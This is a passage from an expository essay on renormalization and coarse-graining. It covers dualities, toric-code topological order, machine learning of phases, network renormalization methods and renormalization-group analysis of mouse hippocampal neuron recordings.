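The second method builds the string quantity from the magnet's symmetry and then fits only the couplings. For a magnet with a coupling of 0.45 between nearest neighbors and 0.05 between diagonal neighbors, it found an approximate dual with couplings of 0.261 and 0.019. The correlations matched closely at short distances and less well at longer ones. Neither method found a new duality.

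Seiberg duality relates certain theories in particle physics that differ in detail but behave identically at large distances, so it is closer to universality than to the exact Ising translation. In *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities*, Heckman, Meynet and colleagues (2026) represent each theory as a network of nodes carrying whole numbers. A duality step changes the number at one node and rearranges the connections around it. Repeated steps can produce infinitely many descriptions, so it is hard to tell whether two theories are related.

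Heckman and colleagues trained neural networks on theories that had up to 13 nodes and were up to 12 steps apart, then used the networks to guide a search for a chain of steps between two theories. Of the methods that always succeeded, the best combined the networks with a strategy modeled on how physicists approach the problem. This method uses a duality rule that physicists already know to get from one theory to the other.

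*DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) presents an automatic checker for claims of Seiberg duality. The checker compares quantities that dual theories must share and tests each theory for internal consistency. Yu then had language models try to repair 145 deliberately broken claims. Letting the models retry after a failed check raised one model's success rate by about 8 percentage points and another's by about 7. A pass means only that the checker found no inconsistency, not that the claim is proved.

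### Which variables are real

Philosophers disagree about what a duality implies for the things its two descriptions mention. De Haro and Butterfield (2017), in *A Schema for Duality, Illustrated by Bosonization*, treat the two descriptions as versions of one underlying theory, much as different sets of matrices can represent one abstract group. If both describe the same physical situation, a realist can believe in the structure they share, called the common core, and treat the rest as an artifact of the description.

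De Haro and Cinti illustrate this with light in empty space. Maxwell's equations keep their form when we swap the electric and magnetic fields, apart from a sign and a change of units. The common core contains an electromagnetic field but does not specify which part is electric. Similarly, the data for the hot dimers fixed the plane of good variables but not the axes within it.

This approach fits the sine-Gordon and Thirring models well. It fits the Ising magnet badly if the two sides are two actual magnets, because a hot magnet and a cold one are different things. De Haro and Butterfield cite Kramers-Wannier duality as an example of duality without physical equivalence. Even if the second set of spins is only another description of one cold magnet, the common core leaves out a real property of the magnet, the direction in which it points.

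In *Duality and Ontology*, Le Bihan and Read survey the alternatives. One is that only one of the two descriptions is correct, but they note that there is usually no principled reason for choosing one over the other. For a real magnet, there is a reason to choose the original spins, because a magnetic field in the laboratory acts on each of them at its own site, whereas acting on one dual spin would require changing a whole string of couplings. But this reason depends on how the magnet interacts with its surroundings, and the probabilities of an isolated Ising model do not provide it.

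Another option, which Le Bihan and Read call pluralism, is that both sets of structures exist together. They consider this strange but coherent. It is less strange for the magnet than for string theory, where it could mean accepting two different spacetimes. We can calculate the disorder parameter from the original spins, so accepting it as real adds only a quantity that is awkward to measure to the magnet.

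Premise (3) therefore holds for some results and not for others. Both descriptions of the Ising magnet give the same critical point, the same exponents and the same energy variable. They differ in which variable of dimension 1/8 is a simple average over a block, and an RSMI network would output that variable. People can therefore agree on the order parameter only if they first choose the same microscopic variables. For a real magnet, the best reason to choose a particular set is that the magnet's surroundings can act on those variables.

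## Topological order: large-scale structure that no local variable carries

A duality can turn a string quantity into a block average, but some phases of matter have large-scale variables that wrap around the whole system and that no block average reveals. Physicists call these phases topologically ordered. The simplest example is the toric code, which Alexei Kitaev proposed in 1997 as a way to store quantum information. His paper, *Fault-tolerant quantum computation by anyons*, applies a similar argument to the electron fluids of the fractional quantum Hall effect.

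### The toric code

Take a square grid on a torus, so that its left side joins its right side and its top joins its bottom. Put a quantum spin on each edge of the grid. The operator $Z$ measures whether the spin is up ($+1$) or down ($-1$), and $X$ flips it. Sang, Zou and Hsieh (2023), in *Mixed-state Quantum Phases*, write the energy as

$$H=-\sum_{\text{squares}}X_1X_2X_3X_4-\sum_{\text{vertices}}Z_1Z_2Z_3Z_4 ,$$

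where each product covers the four edges around a square or the four that meet at a vertex. Each product can be $+1$ or $-1$, and in the ground states, which have the lowest energy, all of them are $+1$.

We can picture a ground state by drawing a string along every edge whose spin is down. The vertex constraint requires an even number of strings to meet at each vertex, so the strings form closed loops. The square constraint requires the state to stay the same when the four spins around any square are flipped. The state is therefore an equal superposition of all the loop patterns that such flips can turn into one another.

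Flipping squares can never create a single loop that goes all the way around the torus, because a flip never changes whether the number of strings crossing a circle drawn around the torus is odd or even. The torus has two independent directions, each with its own parity, so there are four ground states.

No measurement within a patch of the grid can distinguish these four states. Flipping the spins along a string that runs around the torus turns one state into another, and the string can always avoid the patch, so the patch looks the same before and after. The states can be distinguished by a loop operator, which is the product of $Z$ over all the edges that a circle around the torus crosses.

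A cold Ising magnet also has two low-energy states, but the average spin of one large block shows which one it is in. A weak magnetic field, acting on each spin separately, favors one state over the other. *Quantum Computation with Topological Codes* (2015) explains that no local perturbation can favor one low-energy state of the toric code over another on a very large grid.

### Elitzur's theorem

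The Ising gauge theory is a classical relative of the toric code. Its spins also sit on edges, and its energy is $-J$ times the sum, over all squares, of the product of the spins around each square. Flipping the spins on all four edges that meet at a vertex leaves this energy unchanged, because each square contains either two of those edges or none.

In 1975 Shmuel Elitzur proved that a local symmetry like this one cannot break spontaneously. A local quantity that changes sign under the symmetry, such as a single spin, averages to zero in every phase. In a weak field $h$ that favors up spins, flipping the four spins at a vertex changes the energy by at most $8h$, so the average of each is at most $\tanh(4h/T)$. This bound goes to zero with the field for any system size. In an ordinary magnet, the symmetry flips all $N$ spins at once, which changes the energy by an amount that grows with $N$,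 so even a tiny field can align the spins.

The theorem still allows local quantities that the flips don't change, such as the product around a square. In the toric code, even these have the same averages in all four ground states.

### What a block shares with a distant region

RSMI keeps whatever a block shares with an environment beyond a buffer. To apply this to the toric code, replace the entropy $H$ in the definition of mutual information with the entanglement entropy $S$. This measures how uncertain the state of a region is on its own, even when the state of the whole system is known exactly. Levin and Wen, in *Detecting topological order in a ground state wave function*, show that for a loop state like this one

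$$S=(n-j)\ln 2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of spins on the region's boundary and $j$ is the number of separate curves that make up the boundary. Each boundary spin contributes $\ln 2$, but every closed curve has an even number of strings crossing it, which removes $\ln 2$ per curve.

Let the block be a disk with $n_1$ boundary spins, and let the environment be everything beyond a ring-shaped buffer, with $n_2$ boundary spins. The shared information is then

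$$(n_1-1)\ln 2+(n_2-1)\ln 2-(n_1+n_2-2)\ln 2=0 .$$

Measuring the spins in any direction cannot create shared information, so an RSMI network trained on the results would have none to retain.

RSMI can still be useful at a critical point of a gauge theory, where some local quantities have long-range correlations. *Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs Gauge Model* (2023) extended RSMI to allow nonlinear filters and find quantities beyond the leading one, then applied it to such a point.

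### A ring that detects the order

Levin and Wen found a different arrangement of regions that does detect topological order. Divide a thick ring into a top $A$, a bottom $C$ and two sides, together called $B$. The conditional mutual information

$$I(A:C\mid B)=S_{AB}+S_{BC}-S_B-S_{ABC}$$

is the information that $A$ and $C$ share for someone who already knows $B$. The top and sides together form an arch with one boundary curve, as do the bottom and sides. The two sides alone have two boundary curves, and so does the whole ring. The boundary spins cancel, leaving

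$$I(A:C\mid B)=(-1-1+2+2)\ln 2=2\ln 2 .$$

Half of this comes from the strings. An even number of strings cross a closed curve around the ring, so given the crossings in the sides, the parity in the top determines the parity in the bottom. The other half comes from the corresponding rule for products of $X$.

According to *A witness for topological order and stable quantum memories* (2011), these correlations can be detected only on the entire ring, not on any horseshoe-shaped part of it. The quantity is closely related to topological entanglement entropy, the constant $\ln 2$ by which a disk's entropy falls short of $n\ln 2$. Levin and Wen argue that the value stays at $2\ln 2$ under small changes to the state, as long as the ring is thick enough.

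A state can have nonzero topological entanglement entropy without having quantum topological order. *Topological Mixed States* (2025) finds half the toric code's value for a classical random mixture of closed loops with two-valued spins, because the loops still obey the parity rule. Several works cited in *Physical proof of the topological entanglement entropy inequality* (2024) study other states without topological order that also give "spurious" nonzero values.

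### Local steps can preserve non-local order

Local coarse-graining can preserve topological order, as Guifré Vidal's entanglement renormalization shows. In two dimensions, short-range entanglement builds up along block boundaries, so describing each block takes more and more variables as the blocks grow. Vidal's method removes this entanglement by applying local operations across the boundaries before merging each block.

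Aguado and Vidal (2007), in *Entanglement renormalization and topological order*, showed that this method works exactly for the toric code. In the loop picture, the parity rule at a vertex means that three of its edges determine the fourth, so flipping the fourth once for each of the other three that carries a string always leaves it empty. The spin on that edge is then independent of all the others and can be discarded, which merges the two vertices it joined. A similar operation uses the square constraint. Together, these operations make 12 of every 16 spins independent, and the remaining four form a toric code on a grid with twice the spacing.

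On an infinite grid, the toric code is therefore an exact fixed point. On a torus, each step preserves the parities that distinguish the four ground states. Nine steps shrink a torus 1,024 sites around to one two sites around, where the parities involve a few spins. *Axiomatization of the Levin–Wen Wave Function* (2026) notes that the states in a much larger topological family are also exact fixed points of such transformations. *Entanglement Renormalization Circuits for Chiral Topological Order* (2023) extends the approach to a class of states using operations that are only approximately local.

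Each remaining spin says nothing about a distant region on its own. The order survives because the steps preserve the relations between neighboring spins.

Sang and colleagues turned this idea into a general criterion. They call a coarse-graining of a region correlation-preserving if the new variables share as much information with the rest of the system as the old ones did. Here the rest of the system includes the region's immediate neighbors, which RSMI leaves out. They proved that a step has this property exactly when another operation on the same region can undo it for the state in question. If a step loses no shared information, the discarded details are independent of the outside once the kept variables are known, so an operation can regenerate them from the kept variables alone.

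They applied the criterion to a toric code at a temperature above zero, where some of the constraints fail. Each failure is a particle called an anyon. At inverse temperature $\beta$, each square holds an anyon with probability $(1-\tanh\beta)/2$, independently of the others except that the total number is even. The same is true of the vertices. To preserve a block's correlations with everything outside, one needs to keep only whether it holds an odd or even number of each kind of anyon. For 2 by 2 blocks this gives

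$$\tanh\beta'=(\tanh\beta)^4 .$$

Starting from $\beta=2$, the share of squares with an anyon rises from 1.8% to 6.8%, 22% and 45% over three coarse-graining steps. Every temperature above zero flows to infinite temperature, so the toric code has no topological order at any of these temperatures.

Random spin flips at a low enough rate do not destroy the order, because they create anyons in nearby pairs that a local procedure can match up and remove. Sang and colleagues also proved that the quantum information stored in the ground states survives local noise as long as the system stays in the toric-code phase.

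### Hierarchical models with long-range conditional information

Conditional information around a ring signals order in the toric code, but in Chen's model it coexists with a flow to independent spins. That model groups spins in threes, groups the majority spins of those triples in threes, and so on. Spins in the same triple tend to agree, with a coupling of $3^{-p/\nu}$ at level $p$. Replacing each triple with its majority spin preserves all correlations between triples and gives exactly the same model at a temperature $3^{1/\nu}$ times higher.

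If we cut the chain into thirds of $N_B$ spins each, then for $\nu=2$, $T=1$ and large $N_B$, the two outer thirds share about $1/(2N_B)$ nats of information given the middle third. This information vanishes as $N_B$ grows, but slowly, which is why the flow and the long-range dependence are compatible. Blocks must be longer than about $\sqrt N$ to bring a chain of $N$ spins close to complete randomness. Sang and colleagues' definition of a phase allows such blocks, so the model counts as trivial, but a stricter definition allows only blocks that grow as a power of $\log N$. Whether the model is trivial therefore depends on how large an operation can be and still count as local.

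In Chen's other model, a parity tree, conditional information does not fade. The tree starts with one up spin. Each step replaces every spin with two random spins whose product equals it, then copies each of those three times. The table compares the tree with two simpler states. The first column of numbers gives the information the two end spins share given everything between them, and the second gives the information two large outer regions share given a thin buffer between them.

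| State | Two end spins | Two large regions |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet with all spins up or all down | 0 | 0 |
| Random spins with an even number down | $\ln 2$ | $\ln 2$ |
| Parity tree | 0 | $\ln 2$ |

Two distant spins in the tree share no information, so ordinary correlations do not reveal its structure. The structure nevertheless survives if each spin flips with probability $p$, until $p$ reaches about 0.28.

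The obvious coarse-graining reverses the construction by taking a majority vote in each triple and multiplying the two results. This rule puts the threshold at about 0.225, because a vote discards how confident one should be in its result. A rule that loses no information has to keep the probability that the hidden parent spin was up, given the spins in the block. Between the two thresholds, the majority-vote rule leads to randomness even though long-range information remains.

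### What networks learned about topological phases

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained networks on labeled spin configurations. A standard network correctly classified up to 99% of Ising magnet configurations as hot or cold, but did no better than chance on the Ising gauge theory. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the grid, correctly classified all 10,000 gauge-theory test configurations from zero and infinite temperature.

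Carrasquilla and Melko then examined how the network did this. They flipped regularly spaced spins in the zero-temperature configurations, which violated local constraints but preserved the topological order. Accuracy fell to 50% or 55%, depending on the spacing. They also stitched together quarters of different configurations, which broke the extended loops but preserved most local constraints. The network classified these as zero-temperature states with high confidence. Together, the tests showed that it had learned the local constraints rather than the topological order. The labels and the filters, which were the right size to check one square, also helped it substantially.

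Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer (2018), in *Identifying topological order via unsupervised machine learning*, used no labels. They studied the XY model, a grid of arrows that can point in any direction in a plane and tend to align with their neighbors. On a torus, the arrows can make some number of full turns along the way around, and at low temperature this winding number rarely changes. The method, called a diffusion map, compares whole configurations:

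1. Measure how similar each pair of samples is, arrow by arrow.
2. Let a random walker hop between samples, preferring similar ones.
3. Find groups of samples that the walker almost never leaves. Samples with the same winding number form one group, because small changes connect them.

On 2,500 samples of 32 by 32 arrows, the method sorted every sample correctly below the transition. It estimated the transition at $0.90\pm0.05$ in units of $J$; the known value is 0.89. But Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer had chosen the measure of similarity and the five winding sectors, drawing 500 samples from each. The published version, *Identifying topological order through unsupervised machine learning* (2019), also reports success on the Ising gauge theory.

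In *Classifying topological neural network quantum states via diffusion maps*, Teng, Sachdev and Scheurer (2023) extended the method to quantum states and detected the toric code's sectors. They used the energy function to choose the states and had to correct for different network settings that represent the same state.

More recent work has also relied on prior knowledge. In *Machine Learning Topological Order from Defect Partition Functions*, Bitaghsir Fadafan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained restricted Boltzmann machines on critical Ising samples and recovered the modular S-matrix, a table of numbers that characterizes a topological phase. They supplied samples from the different topological sectors. *Quantum circuit complexity and unsupervised machine learning of topological order* (2025) separated toric-code ground states from random unentangled states without labels, although the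 researchers chose which two kinds of state to compare. A similarity measure based on entanglement withstood local disturbances better than one based on the overlap between states.

Learning to represent a topological state is a different task and can be easy. In *Towards Interpretability of Neural Quantum States* (2025), a network learned the ground state of a slightly perturbed toric code more easily than that of an antiferromagnet. Building one of the toric code's local constraints into the network leaves only a constant to learn for the unperturbed model.

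Global parity is much harder to learn from samples. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) tested neural networks on records of which constraints fail in a toric code with random errors. The number of failed constraints is always even, but the networks did not learn this when the error rate was above about 11%. Recurrent networks and transformers gave similar results.

For example, if 100 random bits must have an even sum, any 99 of them are completely random, and the rule is detectable only from all 100 together. A model that misses the rule loses just $\ln 2$ nats of log-likelihood per sample, the same as it would lose by missing one of the planted pairs in the dimer data.

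### Can local summaries capture everything that matters at a distance?

The four ground states of the toric code differ in two large-scale parities. No small local disturbance can change these parities, and an engineer could use them to store two quantum bits. Defining a system's macroscopic variables as the information about each region that remains relevant far away would leave them out, because a toric-code ground state has no such information.

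Someone predicting one block from a distant one can still ignore the parities, because they carry no information about any block. They matter only to someone who can measure or act along a path around the whole torus.

The toric code is a problem for premise (3), the claim that different reasonable procedures agree. RSMI returns nothing for it, while entanglement renormalization preserves its topological order exactly. Both procedures are local. However, RSMI scores each block's summary by how much information it carries about a distant region, whereas entanglement renormalization also preserves the relations between neighboring blocks.

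The toric code is much better evidence for premise (4), that macroscopic variables belong to the system. The number of ground states on a torus and the $2\ln 2$ around a ring stay the same under small changes to the energy function. The choice of formula also matters less than it does for magnetization, because every circle that goes around the torus in the same direction gives the same parity. But an observer has to look at loops to find this out, and the statistics of distant blocks give no reason to look at them.

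## Coarse-graining networks that have no spatial distance

Blocks, buffers and loops all require knowing which parts of a system are near one another. Distance is clear on a grid, and even in the quasicrystal and the rewired network that Gökmen and colleagues studied, it could be measured by counting the links between two vertices. Counting links is much less useful in a social, metabolic or trade network. On a square grid, 24 other sites lie within three steps of any site, but if everyone has 100 acquaintances and these groups hardly overlap, about a million people lie within three steps of any person. A buffer three links wide could then leave almost nothing outside it to serve as the environment.

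Gabrielli, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2024) add in their review, *Network Renormalization*, that the nodes of real networks differ enormously. A few hubs may have thousands of links while most nodes have two or three, so nobody can divide the network into identical blocks. Researchers have tried several substitutes for spatial distance, and one group has tried to work without a substitute.

### Covering the network with boxes

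Song, Havlin and Makse (2005), in *Self-similarity of complex networks*, kept the number of links as the distance:

1. Choose a box size $\ell_B$.
2. Cover the network with as few boxes as possible, so that any two nodes in a box are fewer than $\ell_B$ links apart.
3. Replace each box with a single node, and link two of the new nodes if any link ran between their boxes.
4. Repeat until one node remains.

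On a part of the web with 325,729 pages, the number of boxes fell with box size $\ell_B$ as $\ell_B^{-4.1}$, so doubling the box size left about a seventeenth as many boxes. The number of boxes also followed power laws, with different exponents, in networks of film actors and of interacting proteins in *E. coli* and humans. The share of web pages with $k$ links falls as $k^{-2.6}$, and this pattern persisted through several rounds of coarse-graining.

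A power law is surprising here because the number of nodes within a given distance of a page grows exponentially with that distance. Song and colleagues explain that a cluster grown from a random page soon reaches a hub, so averaging over many such clusters counts the same hubs repeatedly, while a covering counts each hub once.

The smallest covering is hard to compute, and there may be several. Song and colleagues show that the same eight-node network can be covered with four boxes or with five. For the web, though, every covering they tried gave the same exponents. *Complex networks renormalization* (2008) reports that its main results held for two covering algorithms.

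The Internet and the fruit fly's protein network failed the test because the number of boxes did not follow a clear power law. Song and colleagues suggest that this may be because the maps of these networks are incomplete. The method also allows only a few steps on a small-world network before a single node is left, as *Network Geometry* (2020) notes.

### Placing the nodes in a hidden space

García-Pérez, Boguñá and Serrano (2017), in *Multiscale unfolding of real networks by geometric renormalization*, instead infer a space in which linked nodes tend to be close. In their model each node has a position on a circle and a popularity $\kappa$. Two nodes a distance $d$ apart along the circle share a link with probability

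$$p=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{d}{\mu\,\kappa\,\kappa'}\right)^{\beta}},$$

where $\mu$ sets the number of links and $\beta$ sets how strongly links favor short distances. Popular nodes can therefore have links right across the circle. (An equivalent version places the nodes in a hyperbolic plane, with the popular ones near the center.)

The algorithm searches for the positions and popularities that make the real network most likely. It then merges consecutive nodes around the circle in pairs, whether or not they share a link, and links the pairs by the same rule Song and colleagues use for boxes.

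García-Pérez and colleagues tried this on networks of the Internet, airports, human metabolism, human proteins, music and the words of a text. After they allowed for the growing average number of links per node, the networks looked much the same at every level, including in their clustering, which measures how often a node's neighbors are neighbors of each other. The researchers also made small replicas by removing some links from the coarse networks. Simulated epidemics, Ising magnets and synchronizing oscillators behaved much the same on the replicas as on the originals.

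The similarity across levels is weaker evidence than it looks. García-Pérez and colleagues showed that their model approximately keeps its form under this coarse-graining, so any network that fits the model well has to look similar at every level. Gabrielli and colleagues describe a more independent test, in which the method reproduced human brain wiring that had been reconstructed from anatomical data at five resolutions. But the method still assumes a hidden space, and *Geometry-free renormalization of directed networks* (2024) warns that a real network may have none of the features that a given coarse-graining method assumes.

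### Following diffusion

Villegas, Gili and colleagues (2022), in *Laplacian Renormalization Group for heterogeneous networks*, define closeness by how readily something spreads from one node to another. Suppose each node holds an amount of heat $x_i$, which flows along the links:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j A_{ij}(x_j-x_i),$$

with $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise. Let $K_{ij}(t)$ be the fraction of the heat starting at $j$ that is at $i$ after time $t$. The rule is to join $i$ and $j$ if $K_{ij}$ is at least as large as the smaller of $K_{ii}$ and $K_{jj}$, the fractions that the two nodes would keep of their own heat. Every set of nodes connected through such pairs becomes one new node. A longer time gives larger groups, so $t$ does the job of block size.

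Villegas and colleagues tested the method on trees grown by preferential attachment, in which each new node tends to link to a node that already has many links. The average number of links per node and their distribution stayed the same through several steps. A network in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to share a link shrank to a single node. Villegas and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no unique way" to form the groups.

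### One small network, two methods

Two managers, A and B, know each other. Each has three assistants, who know only their own manager. This network has eight nodes and seven links.

With $\ell_B=3$, two people can share a box if they are at most two links apart. Assistants from different teams are three links apart, so covering the network takes at least two boxes, one for each team of assistants. Each manager is within two links of everyone and can go in either box, so there are four smallest coverings. One keeps each manager with their own team, one swaps the managers, and two put both managers in the same box. The method gives no basis for choosing among the four.

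For the diffusion method, put one unit of heat on A and wait until $t=1$:

| Person | Heat at $t=1$ |
|---|---|
| A | 0.176 |
| Each of A's assistants | 0.189 |
| B | 0.088 |
| Each of B's assistants | 0.057 |

Each of A's assistants now has more of the heat than A has kept, so the rule joins them to A. It does not join A to B or to B's assistants. By symmetry, the rule also joins B to B's assistants, so each group is a manager with their own team. Before $t\approx0.81$ the rule joins nobody, and after that the two groups never change.

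All four coverings and the diffusion method produce the same coarse network of two linked nodes. They differ only in which of the original nodes they assign to each coarse node. A statistic of the coarse network can therefore be well defined even when membership in its groups is ambiguous, which may be why the exponents that Song and colleagues measured did not depend on the covering.

### Keeping the same form under any grouping

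Garuccio, Lalli and Garlaschelli (2020), in *Multiscale network renormalization*, gave up on closeness as a guide to grouping. They looked for a model of random networks whose formula stays the same however someone groups the nodes, provided that two groups share a link whenever any of their members do. If links form independently, there is essentially one solution:

$$p_{ij}=1-e^{-\delta\,x_i x_j f(d_{ij})}.$$

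Here $x_i$ measures how strongly node $i$ tends to form links, $\delta$ sets the overall number of links, and $f$ is an optional factor that can depend on the distance $d_{ij}$ or some other relation between nodes $i$ and $j$.

Two groups have no link only if every pair of nodes across them has no link. Without the optional factor, the probability of that is the product of the factors $e^{-\delta x_i x_j}$. The exponents add up to $-\delta$ times the total $x$ of one group times the total $x$ of the other, so the formula also holds for groups, with $x$ replaced by its sum. For example, if $\delta=0.1$, a node with $x=3$ has a 26% chance of a link to a node with $x=1$ and a 45% chance of a link to a node with $x=2$. If the nodes with $x=1$ and $x=2$ merge, both the formula and a direct calculation give a 59% chance of a link to the merged node.

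Garuccio and colleagues tested this on trade among 183 countries in 2011. They set $x$ to a country's GDP and $f$ to one over the distance between two countries, and linked any two countries that traded. They chose $\delta$, the only free parameter, to match the number of links between countries. Then they merged nearby countries into blocks through 17 coarser levels, until 10 blocks remained. The model predicted the density of links, the clustering and each block's number of partners over a wide range of levels.

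This is impressive for a model with one free parameter. It suggests that total GDP, together with a suitably averaged distance, is a good macroscopic variable for predicting whether two groups of countries trade. But it does not identify natural regions of the world economy. Garuccio and colleagues grouped countries by distance, but the same formula would make equally definite predictions if they had grouped them alphabetically.

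*Renormalisation of Inhomogeneous Random Graphs* (2026) contrasts its approach with most methods, which start with one network and look for a good way to group its nodes. It takes the grouping as given and looks for a family of random networks that keeps its form when the nodes are grouped. Follow-up work covers directed links, and *Multiscale Renormalization of Weighted Networks* (2026) covers links of different strengths.

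### Interactions among more than two nodes

When three people write a paper together, their interaction is different from each pair of them writing a paper. *Higher-order Laplacian Renormalization* (Nurisso, Morandini and colleagues, 2024) extends the diffusion method to such group interactions by letting heat flow between groups as well as individuals. For example, heat might pass from one pair to another through the triangles that contain both. The researcher has to choose which kind of group holds the heat and which kind carries it. In most of the systems studied, the structure looked the same across scales only for particular choices.

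Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Simplex path integral and simplex renormalization group for high-order interactions*, add another choice with a method that can coarse-grain the pairwise links according to how things spread through larger groups. Starting with pairs alone does not always avoid the issue, because coarse-graining a network of pairs can produce interactions among more than two nodes, as *Collective dynamics on higher-order networks* (2025) notes, much as an RG step on the square-grid Ising model produces a four-spin coupling.

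### What the disagreements show

Gabrielli and colleagues point out that most of these methods would reduce to the same procedure on a regular lattice. On a square grid, the sites that are few links away are also close in space and the first that heat reaches. In real networks, these notions of closeness differ. This weakens premise (3), that different reasonable procedures agree, because some of the agreement found in magnets may come from the grid.

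Studies of networks grown by preferential attachment have reached very different conclusions. Villegas and colleagues found that trees grown this way keep their form when coarse-grained. Song and colleagues found that versions with three or five links per new node are not self-similar. Garuccio and colleagues conclude that preferential attachment is incompatible with their requirement. The studies did not all use the same version of the model, and each tested for a different property.

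That suggests the methods may disagree because they are used to answer different questions about the network. A direct comparison supports this reading. In *Harmonic morphisms and dynamical invariants in network renormalization*, Guadagnuolo, Nurisso and colleagues (2026) asked when a random walk on the original network matches a random walk on the coarse one. In one of their examples, a group has two neighboring groups. A walker on the coarse network leaves for each with probability 1/2, but a walker on the original network leaves for one with probability 5/8 and for the other with probability 3/8. They proved that the two walks match if and only if every node has equally many neighbors in each group adjacent to its own.

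They then scored three methods by the share of nodes that meet this condition, averaged over groups. On a network of European roads, the diffusion method scored between about 0.73 and 0.83 at the scales they highlight. The hidden-space method rose from about 0.2 at fine scales to above 0.8 at coarse ones. The score for a neural network trained to preserve the overall rates of heat spread fell from 0.5 to almost 0, since it tends to group nodes with similar roles even when they are not close. Averages over 16 networks showed the same patterns. The diffusion method did best overall, but random walks and diffusion are so closely related that the comparison is hardly neutral.

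Even for diffusion, the best way to group a network's nodes depends on whether one wants an exact description or a long-lasting variable. Grouping the network of managers and assistants by role puts both managers in one group and all six assistants in the other. The average heats of the two groups then obey exact equations of their own, and the gap between them closes at a rate of 4. The averages of the two teams obey no such equations, because the flow between teams depends only on the managers' heat rather than on the team averages. But the difference between the teams eventually fades at a rate of only 0.35, so grouping by team gives the longer-lasting variable.

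Some procedures disagree even when they address the same question. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2025) also study diffusion in *Equilibrium-preserving Laplacian renormalization group*, but they call the earlier coarse-graining procedure ad hoc. Their version gives each link between groups a strength and preserves the state that the heat settles into. In a test on a tree, it reproduced the late stages of diffusion much better than a scheme that only recorded whether two groups share a link. It also gives a different result for trees grown by preferential attachment, in a variant where one link can join many nodes. Under repeated steps, these trees drift toward the form of purely random trees. Once the question is fixed, researchers can check which procedure answers it better, as one would expect if the answers are objective relative to a question.

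The other reading is that a network has no preferred macroscopic description. Disagreement between methods can't prove this on its own, and it is probably false of some networks. If a network consists of dense blocks with few links between them, the diffusion method detects one scale for the blocks and another for the whole, and most other methods would probably find the same blocks. For networks without such clear divisions, nobody has found a criterion that selects one grouping unless we first choose what the grouping should preserve. The two readings are compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than the claim that such groupings are objective regardless of that choice.

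All these methods also depend on an earlier choice of what counts as a node. Gabrielli and colleagues note that the available level of detail usually reflects how people collected the data rather than a scale of the system itself. García-Pérez and colleagues found self-similarity in an Internet network whose nodes were autonomous systems (whole networks, each under one operator), whereas Song and colleagues found no clear self-similarity in one whose nodes were computers and routers. The difference could come from the methods or from the choice of nodes.

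In the trade network, each node already represents millions of people and many firms, grouped by political borders. Such grouping can hide important interactions within a node. According to Gabrielli and colleagues, models of the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of Covid-19 that tracked only interactions between aggregates, such as economic sectors or whole populations, missed what happened among the individual firms and people inside them.

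## Renormalization applied to neurons and animal groups

As in other networks, physical distance is a poor guide to which neurons act together, because a cell can connect to others across most of a microscope's field of view. *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2018) uses correlation instead of nearness, since the nearest spins in a magnet are also the most strongly correlated. If RG methods find the same kind of order in brains and animal groups as in magnets, that supports premise (5), which extends the argument beyond physics.

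### Pairing neurons by correlation

A mouse with its head held still ran on a styrofoam ball that moved it along a virtual corridor. For 40 minutes, a microscope recorded 1,485 cells in its hippocampus, a brain region that helps animals navigate. A protein in the cells glowed when they were active. Meshulam and colleagues coarse-grained the recording like this:

1. Calculate the correlation between the activities of every two cells.
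2. Pair the two most correlated cells, then the two most correlated of those that remain, and so on until no pairs are left to make.
3. Replace each pair with the sum of its two activities.
4. Treat the sums as new cells and start again.

Each round doubles $K$, the number of original cells in a cluster. In the first round, 21% of the cells were paired with their nearest neighbor in the tissue. Once clusters held 16 cells, their members were almost as scattered as cells chosen at random.

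A second procedure uses principal component analysis to rank patterns of joint activity, called modes, by their variance, then discards those with the least. In a magnet, the modes are waves and those with the least variance have the shortest wavelengths, so discarding them removes fine detail.

The longer account of this work, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), reports four power laws in three mice:

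| Quantity | Power law | Exponent for independent cells | Exponents in three mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of a cluster's activity | $K^{\alpha}$ | 1 | 1.40, 1.56, 1.73 |
| Minus the log of the probability that a cluster is silent | $K^{\beta}$ | 1 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.86 |
| Variance of the mode of rank $r$ within a cluster | $(K/r)^{\mu}$ | no power law | 0.71, 0.73, 0.83 |
| Time over which a cluster's activity stays correlated | $K^{z}$ | 0 | 0.16, 0.17, 0.34 |

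When a cluster of cells doubles in size, its variance doubles if the cells are independent and quadruples if they are perfectly correlated. In the first mouse, each doubling multiplied the variance by 2.6, up to clusters of 256 cells.

At a fixed point, further coarse-graining would leave the distribution of activity unchanged. The most direct evidence for one came from the modes. If correlations are weak, averaging over more and more cells drives the distribution toward a bell curve. In the mice, the distribution stayed far from a bell curve and barely changed as Meshulam and colleagues cut the number of modes from a sixteenth of the total to less than 1%.

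Meshulam and colleagues also ran three controls. Shifting each cell's record in time by a different amount, which removes the real correlations between cells, returned the first two exponents to 1 and the distribution to a bell curve. A simulated network with random connections showed no scaling either. The third control concerned place cells, which are active only when the mouse is in a particular spot and made up nearly half of the population. The researchers simulated cells that fired with the measured probability at each position but otherwise independently of one another. The variance in this simulation deviated from the best-fitting power law.

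Some of the evidence is weaker. The variance exponent differed between mice by about twice as much as the measurement errors would suggest, whereas systems in the same universality class have identical exponents. In the first mouse, the correlation time increased by a factor of only about 2.2 from 2 cells to 256, a range too small to distinguish a power law from many other slowly rising curves.

Even a genuine fixed point would not provide a list of macroscopic variables, because each round of coarse-graining halves the number of sums and no round is a natural place to stop. Meshulam and colleagues say explicitly that they are looking for simplicity in the space of models, not for a smaller set of variables.

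### Scaling without a critical point

Nicoletti, Suweis and Maritan (2020), in *Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group*, applied the method to models with well-understood critical behavior to find out what it detects. On the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, they obtained $\mu=0.88\pm0.03$, against an exact value of 7/8. Their main test was the contact process, in which active sites on a grid activate their neighbors at a rate $\lambda$ and become inactive at a fixed rate. Activity always dies out below a critical $\lambda$ but can persist above it.

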